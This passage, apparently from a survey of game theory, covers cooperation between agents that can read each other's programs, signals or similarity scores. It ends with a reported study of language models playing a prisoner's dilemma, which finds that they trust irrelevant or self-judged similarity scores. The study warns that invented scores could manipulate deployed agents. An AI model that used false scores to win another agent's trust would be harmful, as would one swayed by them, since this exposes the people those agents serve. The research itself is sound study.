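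The theorem on undetectable deviations explains the defection only at a transparency of 0. At higher levels, different programs lead to different beliefs, so changing a program alters what the partner sees. Between 0 and the thresholds, cooperation fails because of how the programs respond to those beliefs.

The thresholds also depend on the choice of programs. Adding two programs that DupocBot rejects would reduce its starting total from 0.375 to 0.3, so it would probably need more information to recognise a partner. Duclaux and colleagues tried other sets of programs only under full transparency, so the experiment does not show how far the thresholds would move.

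The results also rely on an unproved assumption that, in the two pairings that depend on the unsolved problem, DupocBot cannot find the proof it needs within its length limit. If it can, full cooperation still emerges at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. At the higher levels of caution, cooperation is also possible in some ranges of low transparency, with gaps above them where it is not. The finding that high transparency supports cooperation is therefore more secure than any number in the table.

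### When the program is visible but the facts are not

Even when two agents can read each other's programs, one may have private information that the other lacks. Suppose Rose would sell her bicycle for anything above $80 and Bill would pay up to $100. If Rose reveals her figure first, Bill can offer her $81, and if he reveals his first, she can ask for $99. Rose therefore has a reason to overstate her figure and Bill has a reason to understate his, so they may fail to make a deal that would benefit both.

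*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes agents that can commit to revealing private information only on certain conditions. Rose's program could reveal the $80 only if Bill's program reveals his figure and accepts a price halfway between the two. They would then trade at $90.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, commitments of this kind can support outcomes that are efficient even in hindsight, without a mediator. Once all the information is known, no other outcome would have made one agent better off without making the other worse off. DiGiovanni and Clifton also show how programs can carry out such commitments in an approximate equilibrium, where neither agent could gain more than a small amount by switching.

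In the bicycle example, conditional disclosure overcomes each side's reluctance to speak first, but the figures still have to be true. If Rose could reveal a false figure of $95, the halfway price would rise to $97.50.

### Noisy recognition in a population

In the program game, a player can freely pick any program. Levine and Pesendorfer instead imagine people who follow a fixed rule of thumb in many different dealings, because reconsidering it each time would take too much effort. Before acting, each player receives a private signal about the partner, which might come from the partner's habits, language or gestures. The chance of each signal depends on both players' rules.

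Full cooperation prevails as long as the signal shows without error whether the partner follows the same rule, even if it shows nothing else. If recognition is imperfect, the long-run outcome is not fully efficient. Levine and Pesendorfer find in the published version of their article (2007) that it comes closer to efficiency as the information becomes more accurate. If the information is poor enough, players play the Nash equilibrium of the original game, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection.

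In their model, a new rule usually spreads through chance imitation before it has an advantage. A rule that does badly while rare must reach about half the population by luck to take over. A rule is therefore secure if, in a population containing only it and one rival, it gets a higher payoff than the rival whenever it makes up at least half, and this holds for every rival.

With the cap payoffs, cooperators pass this test only if they are more than three times as likely to trust one of their own kind as to trust an exploiter. Gauthier's inequality gives the same threshold when half the population cooperates. But Gauthier takes the share of cooperators as given. Levine and Pesendorfer explain why the even split is the one that matters in the long run.

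Under the rules that survive, players reward partners who seem likely to play the same way and punish those who seem likely to play differently. Levine and Pesendorfer find that with imperfect information, this sometimes makes the long-run outcome worse than the Nash equilibrium, which players could reach without any signals.

### Seeing only how similar the partner is

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) reduce the information further, so that each agent sees only one number measuring how much its partner's policy differs from its own. The number might come from a mediator, or the agents might know that their policies come from the same code. An agent cannot tell from this number whether its partner is a cooperator, since two exploiters can be as similar as two cooperators. But an agent that cooperates with similar partners can expect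 a similar partner to cooperate too.

In the simplest example, each agent sees a difference equal to the gap between the two agents' thresholds plus random noise, which is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. An agent cooperates if the difference it sees is no greater than its own threshold. If Rose and Bill both choose a threshold of 1, the gap is 0 and the difference they see never exceeds 1, so they always cooperate.

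Suppose Bill lowers his threshold to 0.9 to defect a little more often. The gap is now 0.1, so he sees a difference between 0.1 and 1.1 and defects 20 per cent of the time. The gap also makes Rose's agent defect 10 per cent of the time. With the cap payoffs, Bill gains 0.2 × 1/3 from his own defections and loses 0.1 × 2/3 from hers, so he breaks even. If cooperating gave the partner more than twice what the cooperator gave up, Bill would lose by the change. If it gave less than twice as much, he would gain, and full cooperation would collapse.

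The result depends on how the noise is distributed. If the distribution has a single peak, then with these payoffs both agents must choose the same threshold in equilibrium, and it can be no higher than the peak. If the noise is normally distributed, and so symmetrical about its peak, neither agent cooperates more than half the time. Small errors are then the most common, so a slight change in Bill's threshold near the peak changes his own behaviour too much compared with Rose's.

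Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a single number measuring how much the players' policies differ can support every outcome that full transparency can, if the measure is chosen suitably. Their measure is 0 when both players submit exactly the agreed policies and 1 otherwise. This is the same test CliqueBot uses, except that whoever calculates the number makes the comparison. Such a measure can support very unequal outcomes. Under more natural measures, where nothing looks more similar to a policy than its own copy, games like the prisoner's dilemma have a unique best equilibrium, which gives both players the same payoff.

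Agents do not find these equilibria easily. In simulations where two policies started at random and took turns adapting to each other, they generally ended up defecting. They reached partial cooperation when Oesterheld and colleagues had already trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and to respond selfishly to random policies.

The measured difference is useful only if defecting changes it. If Bill could make his agent defect without affecting that difference, Rose could not detect the change and would have no reason to cooperate, however similar their agents seemed.

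### Language models and similarity scores

Language models often come from the same developer or learn from much the same data, so they may have good reason to expect similar behaviour from one another. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how nine models respond when they learn how similar their partner is. The models received a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent and played a single prisoner's dilemma. The researchers sampled each decision ten times.

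Eight of the nine models almost always defected when the instructions did not mention similarity. When given similarity scores, six models never cooperated at 0 per cent and always cooperated at 100 per cent, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60 and 80 per cent. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini defected at every score, and GPT-4o chose more or less at random throughout. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70 per cent of the time at a score of 80 per cent, but stopped cooperating at higher scores.

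Kundu and colleagues explain this with a simple condition. Suppose Rose is considering a switch from cooperation to defection, and thinks there is a chance x that a similar partner will make the same switch. With the cap payoffs, she saves 1/3 and expects to lose 2x/3, so she should cooperate if x is above a half. Capraro and Halpern's condition gives the same figure for a player who is sure that her partner intends to cooperate. Their translucent player fears that the partner will notice her change of mind and react. Rose's partner does not react to anything, but Rose takes her own decision as evidence of what someone who thinks like her will decide.

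Philosophers disagree about whether that is a good reason to cooperate. It is under evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it indicates about the world. Causal decision theory counts only an act's effects, so it recommends defecting. The models also differed. GPT-5.4 mini tended to treat its partner as a separate decision-maker it could not influence, while other models used the score as the probability that the partner would make the same choice.

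### Do the models know when a score means something?

A score of 80 per cent is useful only if it predicts what the partner will do in the game. To test whether models considered this, Kundu and colleagues told five of them where the score came from, with sources including moral dilemmas, personality questions and a difficult academic exam. As a control, some scores measured agreement between random coin tosses or die rolls, which is unrelated to a partner's disposition.

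The source of the scores made little difference. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B treated the random scores as noise, and even they sometimes cooperated when the score was 100 per cent. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to random scores much as they did to others. An exploiter who can produce a high score on an irrelevant test could therefore win the trust of several of these models without seeming cooperative.

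The researchers also asked models to judge similarity themselves. Each model read another's answers and explanations on a test, without seeing its own, and gave a similarity score that both players later received. These scores ranged from 62 to 99 per cent, and were high even for the academic exam, where the models' actual answers agreed much less often. One of the five models, GPT-5.4 mini, had defected at every score in the first experiment, so a high similarity score was a poor reason to cooperate with it.

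The generous judgements nevertheless raised average payoffs. The models obtained about 62 per cent of the possible gain from cooperating when they used their own judgements, but only about 2 per cent when the exam score measured actual agreement. Overrating similarity helped because most partners also overrated it, so it would not protect against an exploiter who understood how the scores worked.

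These figures come from a small number of samples, and Kundu and colleagues expect that later models may check the source of a score more carefully. They also warn that someone could use invented scores to manipulate agents already in use. An exploiter could then succeed with a false score without passing any test.
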